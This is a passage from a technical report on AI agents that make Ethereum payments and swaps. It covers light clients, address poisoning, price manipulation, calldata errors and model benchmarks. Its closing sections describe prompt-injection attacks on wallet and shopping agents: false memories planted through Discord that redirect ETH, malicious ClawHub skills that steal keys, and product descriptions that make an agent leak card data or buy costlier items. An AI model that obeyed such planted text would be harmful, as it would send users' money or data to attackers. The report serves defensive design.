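The checkpoint must also be genuine and recent. Validators who have withdrawn their stake can no longer lose it as a penalty, so they could sign a false history from the time when they still had it. a16z recommends giving Helios a checkpoint less than two weeks old, but the program only warns about an older one unless the user turns on a strict setting. Helios comes with an initial checkpoint, then saves the latest final block it has seen. If the saved checkpoint is too old, Helios can fetch another from a list of servers that volunteers maintain, but a16z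 calls this a last resort because a server on the list could supply a false checkpoint. Comparing the checkpoint's hash on two or three unrelated sites is safer.

The newest header can still drop out of the chain. Ethereum normally finalizes a block after about 13 minutes, so a wallet might use the newest header to look up a price and a finalized one to confirm a large payment. A server could also withhold new headers to keep the user on old data. The client can detect this by comparing the timestamp of the latest header it received with the computer's clock.

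The main practical difficulty is finding a server that provides proofs, since each new read needs a proof. An early version of a16z's instructions noted that Infura, one of the largest providers, did not offer them. It also called Helios experimental and unaudited, and discouraged using it for high-value transactions. A user who doesn't want to rely on any server can run a full node, which downloads and checks every block. SPIRENS's *Helios (trustless light client)* estimates that this takes a 4 TB disk and a week to synchronize.

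### Proofs of finality and of whole blocks

Lion's August 2026 draft would abolish the sync committee and have light clients check a zero-knowledge proof that validators with two-thirds of all stake had voted to finalize a block. Lion reports that one GPU can now produce such a proof within 6.4 minutes, and that checking it takes milliseconds. Boundless' *The Signal* describes a project to publish these proofs for free as the chain advances.

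This would make lying far more expensive, because reversing a final block would cost validators a third of all stake, or about 14 million ETH. A rival proposal would keep the committee and penalize members who sign false headers, but its 512 validators have only about 24,000 ETH at stake between them. A trader's wallet would still need another way to read current prices, because a final block is already some 13 minutes old before anyone starts on the proof.

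The change would also break every existing light client. Lion therefore wants reliable public proof services to exist before the change takes effect, but the draft doesn't specify these services or include a way to pay their operators.

Neither kind of light client checks that validators ran a block's transactions correctly. Full nodes check this by rerunning every transaction. *EIP-8025* (Wedderburn, Drake and colleagues, 2025) proposes that volunteers publish a proof of each block's execution, which other computers could check without storing the chain's data. *EIP-8025* (von Daniels, 2026) explains that checking a proof takes about as long for a block ten times larger. The proofs would be optional at first, and validators would still rely on running the transactions themselves.

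von Daniels proposed this in May for Hegotá, the upgrade that is to follow one called Glamsterdam. Glamsterdam itself still had no date for the main network in late November, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). A wallet built now therefore has to rely on the sync committee, and should be able to switch later.

### Finding the right contract

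A light client can prove what code is at an address, but not whether the contract belongs to the exchange or to a thief. Anyone can create a token, name it USDC and give it six decimal places, like the real one. The name is text that the contract returns, so it can also contain hostile instructions for the model that reads it. The exchange's front end normally supplies the right addresses, so an agent that bypasses it needs another source for them.

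| Source | What it establishes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Name Service | The controller of a name chose this address, and a light client can usually prove the record | The name is a misspelling, has expired and changed hands, or has a thief in control of it |
| Registry signed by the exchange | The holder of the exchange's signing key published this address | The user started with the wrong key, someone stole the key, or the entry is out of date |
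| Token list, a file of token names, addresses and decimals | The list's maintainer accepts this address as the token | The maintainer let in a fake, or an intruder changed the file. Most lists omit exchange contracts |
| Verified source code | The published source produces the code at this address | A thief can publish source too, or copy the exchange's code and name himself as owner |
| The user's address book | The user approved this address before | It has no entry for a first visit, a wrong entry stays wrong, and malware can edit it |

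For someone who uses the same few applications, the address book is the best of these. It needs no outside party once an address is entered, and the guard can enforce it by refusing any contract that is not in it. The difficulty is in adding a new entry. Checking the address against a second source helps only if the two sources are independent. A token list, a label on a block explorer (a website that displays the chain's contents) and a search result may all have copied the exchange's website, so one break-in there could corrupt all of them.

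Users usually rely on a block explorer's statement that a contract's published source code matches the code on the chain. Once the code hash has been proved, the user's own computer can check this by compiling the source and comparing the result with the on-chain code, allowing for values that the contract's creator set at launch. The model can then read source code that is known to match the contract, but it can't learn from that code who owns the contract.

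The code at a correct address may also change later, because many contracts are upgradeable in the same way as USDC. When the user adds an entry, the guard could record the code hash and the address of the underlying program, then prompt the user again if either changes.

The model's memory is a poor source of addresses. It may have seen the USDC address thousands of times in training and reproduce it correctly, but a less common address is forty seemingly random characters that it could easily get wrong, and one wrong character can send money to an account that nobody controls. Most software capitalizes some letters of an address to form a checksum, which catches nearly all random errors but doesn't catch a thief's address, because that has a valid checksum too. The model should therefore only name an entry, such as "USDC", and the guard should insert the address.

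### Look-alike addresses

People often copy a recipient's address from their transaction history and compare only the first and last few characters. Address poisoning exploits this habit. The attacker finds an address that a victim pays regularly and generates new keys until one produces an address with the same beginning and end. Matching four characters at each end takes about 16^8, or 4.3 billion, attempts, which a graphics processor can do quickly.

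The attacker then puts the look-alike address into the victim's transaction history. The attacker can send the victim a tiny payment from that address, or transfer zero tokens from the victim's account to it. Many token contracts let anyone make such a transfer, because moving zero tokens requires no allowance. After a zero-token transfer, the history seems to show that the victim paid the look-alike. A light client does not protect against either method, because the entries are on the chain and their proofs are valid.

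Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, searched two years of records from Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, a similar network, and found 270 million poisoning attempts against 17 million victims. Only 6,633 attempts succeeded, or about one in 40,000. They took at least $83.8 million, an average of about $12,600 each. Attempts are so cheap that attackers can profit despite the low success rate.

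An agent told to "send 500 USDC to the address I paid last week" could fall for this too. Software can compare all forty characters of an address, but that does not help if the agent chose the most recent matching entry in the history and the attacker put it there. A small test payment does not help either if the agent looks up the address in the history again for the main payment. The guard should accept recipients only from the address book, and the wallet should suggest new entries only from payments that the user's own key signed. This excludes incoming payments and zero-value transfers that a stranger started.

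### Prices

A false price can cost the user money even when every address is right, because the wallet uses the price to set the swap's minimum output. Suppose ETH trades at $2,500 but the RPC server reports $2,600. The user expects 0.3846 ETH for 1,000 USDC and, with the usual 0.5% tolerance, signs a swap with a minimum output of 0.3827 ETH. Someone who trades ahead of the swap can now take up to 0.0173 ETH, about $43. With the correct price, the loss would have been limited to $5. a16z crypto describes how an RPC provider could do this and keep the profit, but says the attack had not yet happened at the time of writing.

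With a light client, the agent can query the exchange's contract for a quote and verify that the server hasn't falsified the result. The quote is still only what one contract would pay at one moment. A contract with small reserves may give a bad price, and a large trade can distort an otherwise good price for a block or two.

The agent therefore needs a second source for the price, as it does for a new address. It could use another exchange contract with large reserves or a price oracle, a contract in which a group of operators regularly posts prices from many markets. A light client can prove what the operators posted but not that the prices were right, and they may lag when the market moves fast. A trading company's website has more current prices but offers no proof of them. The guard can compute the minimum output itself from two of these sources and refuse the swap if their prices differ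 by more than, say, 1%.

### Sending the swap and checking the receipt

A server can attach proofs to balances, receipts and logs, but Helios' *Verifiable API* lists sending a transaction among the requests that cannot have a proof. The user can send the signed swap to several servers in case one withholds it. This costs nothing extra, because each transaction has a sequence number, called a nonce, and the chain executes only one transaction with a given nonce from each account.

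If a server falsely reports that a swap failed, an agent that retries with the next nonce may trade twice. The agent should reuse the old nonce until it has proof of what happened. Many exchange contracts also accept a deadline, which limits how long a server can hold a swap while the price moves against the user.

Transactions normally wait in a public pool, the mempool, where anyone can read them. Traders watch it for swaps to exploit. In a sandwich attack, a trader buys just before the user, which raises the price, and sells just after. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) warns that agents should treat the mempool as hostile for this reason.

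The user can instead send the swap privately to the companies that assemble blocks, or to a relay that forwards it to them. Other traders then don't see the swap in advance, but the relay does, and the user depends on its promise not to trade on that information. A dishonest RPC server can also use this private route to send its own sandwich attack without competition. Private submission may take longer, since not every company that assembles blocks will receive the swap. The choice makes little difference for a small trade with a tight minimum, but half a percent of a large trade is worth stealing, so a relay with a reputation to protect is probably safer.

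Whoever assembles a block can also leave a transaction out. The FOCIL proposal would let groups of validators list waiting transactions that the next block must include. According to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), an AI-written news report, developers removed it from the Hegotá upgrade in early December to concentrate on defenses against quantum computers. FOCIL would not have helped against an RPC server that doesn't forward a transaction, because validators can only list transactions they have received.

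A light client does not improve privacy, because each request for a proof names the account. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin advises builders of wallet tools to look for ways to read the chain and send transactions without requiring much trust or revealing much information.

Once a block includes the swap, a receipt records whether it succeeded, how much gas it used and which events the contracts logged. The header commits to a receipts root as well as a state root, so the user can verify a receipt the same way as a balance. *Proof namespace*, part of the documentation for the Ethereum node software Nethermind, describes a request that returns two Merkle proofs, one showing that the block contains the transaction and one showing that it contains the receipt. The light client checks both against the signed header.

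The agent should then check that the receipt shows the intended outcome, because a successful status means only that the code ran without an error. The log should show 1,000 USDC leaving the user's account. ETH payments leave no log entry, so the agent has to compare proved ETH balances from before and after the swap, allowing for the gas fee. If the server reports that no receipt exists, the agent can request a proof of the account's nonce. If the nonce has not gone up, the swap has not run, and the signed transaction could still go through later.

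## Turning a request into a transaction

Once the agent has proof of the balances, has checked the addresses and has found a fair price, it can write the swap transaction. An exchange's front end does this with code that programmers have already written and tested, but a model may have to work out each transaction from scratch. The model's success rate depends largely on how much of this work the wallet's designers leave to it.

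### From the sentence to the calldata

The request "Swap 1,000 USDC for ETH" leaves out most of what the two transactions must contain. Suppose the exchange works like Uniswap v2, where users call a contract called the router.

1. **Find the contracts.** The guard's address book supplies the addresses of USDC and the router.
2. **Choose the function.** The router has one function called swapExactTokensForETH and another called swapExactETHForTokens. This trade needs the first, which takes five values: the amount to sell, the minimum ETH to accept, the list of tokens to trade through, the recipient and a deadline.
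3. **Convert the amount.** With USDC's six decimal places, the amount to sell is 1,000,000,000 base units.
4. **Set the minimum output.** Taking 0.5% off the expected 0.4 ETH leaves 0.398 ETH, or 398,000,000,000,000,000 base units.
5. **Set the deadline.** Ethereum counts time in seconds since the start of 1970. The agent program reads the computer's clock and adds, say, 1,200 seconds, after which the router will refuse the swap.
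6. **Encode the call.** The function code and the five values take up 164 bytes. A list has no fixed length, so its 32 bytes only point to the end of the calldata, where the list's length and its two token addresses take up another 96 bytes. The total is 260 bytes.
7. **Put the approval first.** The transaction that gives the router its allowance of 1,000,000,000 base units gets the next unused nonce, and the swap gets the one after, because the chain runs an account's transactions in nonce order. In the opposite order, the router could not take the USDC and the swap would fail.

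Once the user has chosen the tokens, the amount and the tolerance, the rest is lookup and arithmetic, which a short program can get right every time. A model can also do it, but it has no clock and sometimes makes mistakes in long numbers.

The plan can also go wrong halfway, for example if the approval fails or the price moves before the swap. *ChainClaw* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a separate module to handle this. The module compares the remaining plan with the chain's current state and the record of earlier steps, then lets the agent continue or makes it retry, plan again or stop.

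### What a misplaced decimal does

The result of a unit error depends on which number it affects.

| Mistake | What the calldata then means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sale amount left as 1,000 | Sell 0.001 USDC | The swap fails, because this cannot bring in 0.398 ETH |
| Sale amount converted with 18 decimals | Sell a quadrillion USDC | The swap fails, because the user has too little |
| One extra zero in both the sale amount and the allowance | Sell 10,000 USDC | If the user has that much, the swap sells ten times too much |
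| Allowance converted with 18 decimals | The router may take a quadrillion USDC | The approval succeeds and covers any USDC the account ever holds |
| Minimum converted with six decimals | Accept 0.000000000000398 ETH | The swap succeeds at almost any price |
| Minimum one decimal place too low | Accept 0.0398 ETH | The swap succeeds, and other traders could take up to about $900 of it |

Errors in the allowance and the minimum are more dangerous than those that make the swap fail, because the contracts accept the wrong values and, unless someone exploits them, the user gets the expected 0.4 ETH and notices nothing. A test that only checks whether the transaction runs will miss these errors.

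Percentages cause similar trouble, since "0.5" can mean half a percent or one half. In *DeFiFlowBench*, Kumar, Arora and colleagues (2026) had models write trading plans that could include a limit on how far a trade may move the price. In 53 plans the limit had no unit. Reading the numbers below one as fractions instead of percentages changed the outcome of 17 plans, and seven of those then made trades that the researchers classed as unsafe. A wallet can avoid the ambiguity by requiring a unit with every number.

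### Where the minimum output comes from

The gap between the price a user expects and the price the trade gets is called slippage, and the minimum output limits it. The protection is only as good as the price behind it. An exchange of this type keeps a pool of each pair of assets and sets the price by their ratio, so a large purchase of ETH makes ETH more expensive for the buyer while the trade is going through. The pool keeps the product of its two reserves constant, apart from fees. With a 0.3% fee, a sale of *a* USDC into a pool of *U* USDC and *E* ETH pays out

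*E* × 0.997*a* / (*U* + 0.997*a*).

Suppose the agent swaps 1,000 USDC in a small pool that holds 10,000 USDC and 4 ETH. The ratio implies a price of $2,500 per ETH, but the formula gives 4 × 997 / 10,997, or 0.3626 ETH. If the agent takes a quote from the pool and subtracts 0.5%, it gets a minimum of 0.3608 ETH. The swap meets this minimum, but the user still loses about $93 compared with the market price. A minimum of 0.398 ETH, based on a price from outside the pool, would have stopped the trade.

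Kumar and colleagues found that models often miss this distinction. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini 87 new requests and ran the resulting trades against a simulated pool. With ordinary prompts, each model made 14 to 19 trades that moved the price by more than 5%. They then passed saved model outputs through a layer of ordinary code that filled in missing safety settings. The same outputs produced 14 to 17 unsafe trades without the layer and none with it.

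Telling the models to make the plan safe also brought the count to zero, but reworded requests sometimes undid the effect. The layer added missing limits but didn't correct bad ones, so a plan that allowed a 50% price change kept that limit. In a separate test of 36 cases, two unsafe trades got through. A stricter version that capped the limit at 3% let none through, although the researchers designed it after seeing the failures.

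The tolerance must also cover the exchange's fee. Even a very large pool that charges 0.3% pays out only 0.3988 ETH for the user's 1,000 USDC. A minimum of 0.398 ETH then leaves about 0.2% for price movements, and the swap may fail often in a busy market. The guard can subtract the known fee first and apply the tolerance to what remains. With a looser tolerance, fewer swaps fail, but traders who jump ahead of the user can take more.

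### Three ways to divide the work

A designer can have the model write the calldata directly, fill in a form that ordinary code turns into calldata, or state only the result the user wants.

| Design | Left to the model | Done by others | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free calldata | Contract, function, units, minimum, deadline, encoding and order | The guard checks and signs | A mistake is possible in every part |
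| Typed fields | The kind of action, the tokens, the amount and any recipient | Local code looks up addresses, does the arithmetic, encodes and orders the calls | It covers only actions for which someone has written a form |
| Desired outcome | The tokens, the amount, the minimum and the expiry time | Outside traders find a way to deliver, and a contract enforces the minimum | It needs willing traders and a good minimum |

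Free calldata is the most flexible design, since the model can call any contract whose code it can read, including newly deployed ones. It is also the hardest for the guard to check, because the guard may not recognize the function the model chose.

With typed fields, the model might produce only "sell: USDC, amount: 1,000, buy: ETH, tolerance: 0.5%". In *Model Context Contracts*, Bandara, Shetty and colleagues (2025) built a similar system on a research blockchain called Rahasak. Each contract function has a matching entry on a local menu. If a user asks to send 100 tokens to Alice, the model picks the transfer entry and fills in the name and amount, and a server calls the function. They trained a version of Meta's Llama-4 for this task and compressed it to run in Ollama. Their server passes values straight to the contract, but for Ethereum it could also convert units and compute the minimum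 amount of ETH to accept.

Programmers have to write and maintain the forms, and a bug in one would affect every user. But they can test each form thoroughly before release. A form also limits the model's mistakes to ones a user can spot, such as the wrong token or amount.

In the third design, the user signs an intent, which states the result they want, instead of a transaction. *INTENT2TX* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "exchange 1 ETH for at least 2500 USDC". Companies or programs called solvers compete to carry out the intent. For the report's example swap, the user would sign an offer of 1,000 USDC for at least 0.398 ETH, valid for 20 minutes. A solver could trade through several exchanges or use its own ETH. It then submits the signed offer to a contract, which takes the USDC only if the user receives at least the minimum amount of ETH.

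The solver handles the route and usually pays the gas, so the model has much less to get wrong. The contract enforces the offer, so the user doesn't have to trust a solver with the money, but still depends on solvers to take part and compete. If the model sets the minimum at 0.0398 ETH, competition may still bring the payout close to 0.4 ETH, but the contract would allow a lone solver to keep most of the difference. The contract also usually needs an allowance, and solvers are of little use for actions other than trades, such as voting on a proposal.

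Typed fields seem the best default for an ordinary user's payments and swaps, with the signed outcome as an alternative where several solvers compete. Free calldata makes sense for unfamiliar applications if the wallet limits and checks it more strictly. Intents still need a good model because, as Pan and colleagues point out, something has to turn a vague sentence into exact terms.

### How often models get it right

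Pan and colleagues built Intent2Tx to measure the translation of requests into transactions. They started with more than a million contract calls made on Ethereum over 300 days, from March 2025 to January 2026. After they discarded failed, trivial and unreadable calls, 29,921 single transactions remained. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote the request a user might have made for each one. The researchers also created 1,575 multi-step tasks by joining transactions that the same account had made within a short time.

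The test is close to the typed-field design but leaves more to the model. The model gives the contract, its address, the function and every value in base units, and ordinary code encodes them. The test covered 16 models, first without examples and then with three similar examples from the dataset. All models received an address book of common tokens and exchanges.

The stricter of the two scores required every value in an answer to match the original transaction. On single transactions, models passed 0 to 6% of the time without examples and 19 to 42% with them. On multi-step tasks, they passed 0 to 11% of the time without examples and 10 to 32% with them.

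These figures understate what the models can do. Many swaps include a deadline that isn't in the request, so no model could match it. Some requests are also wrong. One sets a minimum of 153.71 million units of a token, but if the token has the usual 18 decimals, the original transaction required ten times as many. Another gives a time on 5 May 2025, but the deadline in the original transaction was 3 May.

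The second score is more useful. The researchers copied Ethereum's state from one block before each original transaction and tested the model's version on the copy. They recorded whether it ran and whether its balance changes matched the original's to within 1%. They did this only for single transactions. The table shows six of the 16 models, including the three with the smallest stated parameter counts.

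| Model | Ran, no examples | Right result, no examples | Ran, with examples | Right result, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 21% | 51% | 49% |
| Ministral 14B | 20% | 19% | 54% | 52% |
| GLM 4 32B | 43% | 38% | 66% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 62% | 71% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 47% | 73% | 71% |
| GPT 5.2 | 62% | 54% | 74% | 70% |

The examples mattered more than the size of the model. GLM 4 32B, which when compressed fits on a laptop with 24 GB of graphics memory, did better with examples than any of the 16 models did without them. Examples take up little disk space, so a local wallet could store thousands of them. However, the researchers chose examples mainly for using the right contract and function. A wallet would have to choose examples before the right function had been identified, so they would probably help less.

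Without examples, GPT 5.2 always produced output in the required format, but only 62% of its transactions ran and only 54% had the right result. The transactions that lose money are those that run but do the wrong thing. They made up about one in eight of the transactions that ran without examples, and about one in 16 with examples. These counts may miss some errors, because comparing balances would not necessarily reveal an allowance that was too large.

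Small models made several kinds of mistakes. Asked to sell a token for ETH, Llama 3.1 8B chose the function that buys tokens with ETH. It also wrote the amounts as decimal fractions, which the contract cannot accept. In a multi-step task, Ministral 14B picked the right order of operations but filled in an all-zero address. Claude Haiku 4.5 set the deadline for a swap about eight months before the date of the original trade, so the router would have rejected the swap.

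### Training a small model for the job

Pan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B, an open model small enough for many laptops, on the dataset. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They compared seven training sets, ranging from 200 to 28,776 examples, and tested on the same 1,145 tasks each time.

Larger training sets generally gave better results. The model improved most at choosing the right contract and function and at filling in the values. Its rate of fully correct answers was still rising with the largest set. It became slightly worse at following the required format, perhaps because the larger sets contained more varied transactions.

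The improvement carried over only partly to new kinds of task. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on common actions such as transfers, swaps, lending and staking, then tested it on rarer ones. It got better at tasks involving collectibles and vaults (contracts that invest users' deposits). It remained weak or got worse at governance votes, supplying assets to exchanges and miscellaneous tasks. A specially trained local model would therefore suit someone who mostly makes payments and swaps, but it could handle unfamiliar applications poorly.

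### Free-form code and newer models

*EVM-QuestBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the design that leaves the most to the model. Twenty models wrote code to build transactions on a copy of BNB Smart Chain. Sixty-two tasks required one action and 45 required several, such as approving a token and then swapping it. Each model attempted every task five times, with different amounts each time.

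Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, passing an average of 35 single-action tasks and 41 multi-step ones. Models could query the chain and retry after an error on the multi-step tasks but had only one attempt at each single action, which helps explain Claude's higher pass rate on the longer tasks. Qwen3-30B passed about 11 and 8. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model of the same size specialized in programming, passed an average of fewer than one of each. On the multi-step tasks, it repeatedly failed at basic requirements such as loading the library that builds transactions, which it would not have needed to do if it only had to fill in a form.

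About 66% of all attempts scored points with exactly the right amounts, and nearly all the rest scored nothing, so close misses were rare. Many failures were harmless because the code did not run or the chain rejected the transaction. The worrying failures were incorrect transactions that went through. For example, when the request was to transfer 15% of the user's BNB, some weaker models sent 15 BNB. Typed fields would help only if the form had separate entries for a percentage and a fixed amount.

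The models in both studies are now several generations old. *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tested 15 newer and older models on tasks involving NFTs, tokens that each represent one unique item. The models must read contracts, query a local chain, and submit transactions in the right order. They must also recognize when a request is impossible or when they need to ask the user a question. Ordinary swaps require similar work, though the benchmark doesn't cover them.

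Qwen3.8-27B completed 90% of the feasible tasks that the researchers designed and 93% of those based on real contracts. The larger and older gpt-oss-120b completed 19% and 46%, even though it had ranked seventh of 20 in EVM-QuestBench. Laptop-sized models have therefore improved a great deal at this kind of work, although each model attempted each task only once. Qwen3.8-27B would need about 13.5 GB if compressed to half a byte per parameter, but compression might reduce its accuracy.

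The small models were much worse at handling requests that left out a necessary detail. Ten of the designed tasks required a clarifying question, such as whether to overwrite someone's existing rental of an NFT. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each responded with a question in eight of the ten, Qwen3.8-27B in one, and Gemma 4-31B in none. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the difference is large. In a wallet, the same weakness could turn "swap some of my USDC" into a trade of an amount the user never chose. A form can require an amount, but the wallet must also check that the amount came from the user rather than the model.

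Wang and colleagues also gave models the same instruction twice with one fact about the chain changed. In one pair, the user wants to give Bob an NFT but keep the 50 USDC in an account attached to the NFT. The agent should withdraw the USDC before transferring the NFT if the account is unlocked, and stop if it is locked. Transferring the NFT directly is a valid transaction, but it also gives Bob control of the money. GPT-6.1 Sol handled both versions correctly in 42 of 45 such pairs, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 21.

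### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 on paper after he had asked for about $320. Its developer, pashpashpash, describes the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent ran on Solana, another blockchain, and had its own wallet with $50,000 and a social media account where people often asked it for money. Strangers had created a token named after the agent and given the agent 5% of the supply. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sent them to someone who asked.

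The agent's program then crashed, and the developer had to start a new session. The agent read its old conversations and picked up the habit again, but it had no record of the tokens it already held. When a man asked for 4 SOL, Solana's currency, to pay for his uncle's treatment, the agent bought about $300 worth of the token and checked its balance. It found 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent them.

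Other accounts give different causes. Barrientos, in *Epic Crypto Fail*, blames a technical error in an API, the interface between two programs. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) says the bot misread the request. The developer's explanation is the most detailed, and he could inspect the agent's records. But he had a reason to tell a good story, and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The token's price rose after the transfer, and the agent kept earning fees from the trading.

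If the developer is right, the agent sent the intended token to the intended recipient and read its balance correctly, but used the whole balance as the amount. Perfect encoding would not have prevented that error. Ordinary code could have calculated the gift from the $320 request and the token's price, or subtracted the balance before the purchase from the balance after it. It could also have checked the balance at the start of the session instead of leaving the agent to rely on old conversations.

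A spending limit in the guard would have stopped the transfer whatever the cause, if the guard could value the tokens. That is difficult for a new token with few buyers. SolanaFloor puts the tokens' value at about $441,000 when the agent sent them, but the recipient reportedly sold them within 15 minutes for only about $40,000. A guard without a reliable price for a token could limit the share of the balance sent in one transfer and require the user's approval for anything larger.

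## Hostile inputs and how to contain them

Lobstar Wilde sent too much by mistake, but an attacker can use prompt injection to cause such a transfer on purpose. Wallet agents are attractive targets because they read a lot of text from strangers and can make irreversible payments.

### Why a model follows text it was only meant to read

The agent program gives the language model one long sequence of tokens, made up of the program's standing instructions, the user's request and any tool results, with special markers between the parts. Training teaches the model to give the user's words more weight than text from a web page, but this tendency varies with the wording, and nothing inside the model enforces it. An Ethereum contract, by contrast, stores a cryptocurrency token's name as data and will not run it as code, whatever text it contains.

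Telling the model to ignore all outside instructions would break many tasks. An exchange's documentation is mostly instructions, such as "approve the token before calling the router", and an agent new to the exchange has to follow them. The model must determine which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can write instructions that appear to serve it.

Running the model at home doesn't protect an agent from hostile inputs, because the model still reads the same text. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin quotes a report on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, to show how easily a web page can take over an agent. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer had OpenClaw summarize several web pages, one of which contained instructions to download and run a script.

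Open weights give the attacker an advantage. Anyone can download the user's model, privately test thousands of attacks on it and read its reasoning after each one. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks get stronger when the attacker can see the target's reasoning. A company that hosts a model can notice repeated attacks and retrain it, whereas a local model stays the same until its user replaces it. However, the local user controls what the agent reads and which tools it has.

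### What a wallet agent reads

| Channel | Why the agent reads it | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | To find prices or compare exchanges | A false price that weakens the swap's minimum output, or a trade at the attacker's exchange |
| Messages | To act on a bill or a friend's request | A payment, or private data in the reply |
| Documentation | To learn which contract and function to call | A call to the attacker's contract, or an unlimited allowance |
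| Token names | To list what the user owns | A way to reach the model when the user has only asked for a balance |
| Contract comments | To judge whether a contract is safe | A favorable report on a contract that steals deposits |
| Tool outputs | To use a quote, a search result or a simulation | A repeated payment, if the output falsely reports that the first one failed |
| Stored memory | To recall habits and earlier payments | A false "usual address" that diverts payments for months |
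| Installed skills | To learn how to do a task | Lasting influence over the agent, and access to the computer's files if the skill includes a program |

A light client doesn't filter out hostile text, because it proves only that the text is on the chain. Anyone can send a new token to any address for the price of the gas, so an attacker can reach thousands of wallets cheaply.

The wallet can keep much of this text away from the model. It can show the model only tokens from the address book, under the names the user gave them. It can delete comments from a contract's source code before the model reads it, because comments do not affect what the contract does. When a tool should return a price, the agent program can reject anything that is not a number. Web pages, messages and documentation are harder to clean up because the agent has to read their prose.

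### False memories

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports early tests of a wallet agent built on ElizaOS, a framework whose bots together managed more than $25 million. The researchers gave the agent an Ethereum wallet and an X account, then replied to it on X with a request for 0.001 ETH. The agent paid, first on a test network and then in real ETH. ElizaOS hid the private key from the model, but the model could still send money through the wallet plugin.

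The researchers then labeled text from X as untrusted data and told the model not to act on it. This stopped the simple attack but not an attack on the agent's memory. ElizaOS stored conversations from all users and platforms in one database and later fed parts of them back to the model. On the chat service Discord, the researchers sent the agent a message with an invented conversation, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. When someone on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the ETH to the attacker's address.

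To measure the problem, the researchers built CrAIBench, a set of simulated blockchain tasks such as transfers, trades and votes. They tested four closed models on 135 multi-step tasks with 564 attacks, placing the hostile text either in data returned by a tool or in the agent's memory. Attacks through tool data almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four, but attacks through memory succeeded 55.1% of the time. Security warnings in the agent's instructions, including one to ask the user before every payment, helped much less against false memories than against hostile tool data. The researchers think this is because the model treats what looks like its own history as reliable.

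The 55.1% figure assumes the attacker has already written to the memory, so the full attack would succeed less often. A personal agent is also harder to reach than a bot that strangers share on Discord, but it could still save a summary of a hostile web page and act on it weeks later. A wallet can avoid most of this danger by starting every payment with an empty memory and looking up past payments in the guard's log, which the model cannot edit.

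### Malicious skills

A skill is a text file, often with programs attached, that gives an agent instructions for a task, such as trading on a particular exchange. OpenClaw's users share skills through a public registry called ClawHub. According to *ASTELD* (2026), anyone with a week-old account on the code-sharing site GitHub could publish there.

Thieves soon uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub. The security company Koi examined 2,857 skills there in early 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. A later scan found at least 824 among more than 10,700, or about 8%. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. These figures don't measure how many people installed the skills.

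*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 607 of them asked the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite first. A sandbox limits the damage if the agent installs the program inside it, but doesn't help if the user installs it by hand.

Scanning is unreliable too. *ASTELD* points out that a skill can do harm through plain-language instructions alone, which malicious-code scanners will miss. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) ran three scanners on 61,990 skills, and the scanners disagreed on 23,702. Nearly 78% of the listings had no stars or comments to guide users.

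A malicious skill may do more damage on a home computer than on a hosted service, because the wallet's files are often on the same machine. A wallet agent should probably run no third-party skills. The typed forms described earlier cover payments and swaps.

### False facts and the AP2 attacks

An attack does not have to contain an instruction. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tests the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's system that lets agents shop on a person's behalf. AP2 uses signed records of the user's request, the cart and the payment so that each party can verify the purchase. According to its security document, "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", and the protocol relies on spending limits and similar constraints to contain the damage.

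The researchers played a dishonest merchant who controls only the product descriptions. They tried three attacks on the inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use or will move to.

| What the description contained | Effect on the agent | Success |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to look up another customer's payment method | It fetched that customer's card details | 90% of 50 trials |
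| An instruction to change the cart | It added an item, raised a price or redirected the payment | 56% of 50 trials |
| A false fact, such as that a more expensive product had replaced the cheaper one | It chose the more expensive product | 73.3% of 90 trials |

The two attacks that used instructions succeeded only 32% and 14% of the time with their first wordings. The researchers reached the higher rates after two rounds of rewriting.

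A false fact contains no instruction, so a model trained to refuse planted instructions has nothing to refuse. In a wider test of 27 models, false facts changed the outcome in 71.8% of trials. A few models did much better. In 32 trials where the false fact promoted a product, Claude Opus 5 never acted on it and Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so once. In a related test, Opus often checked with the merchant or suggested another product. Google's consumer assistant rejected a false claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but accepted it in all 12 trials when the assistant fetched it from a web page.

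The same attack could work on a wallet agent. A page might contain a notice that an exchange has retired its router and moved to a new address. Exchanges do make such announcements, so the agent can't tell from the text alone whether this one is true. An address book would stop the swap, but only until the user accepts the new entry.

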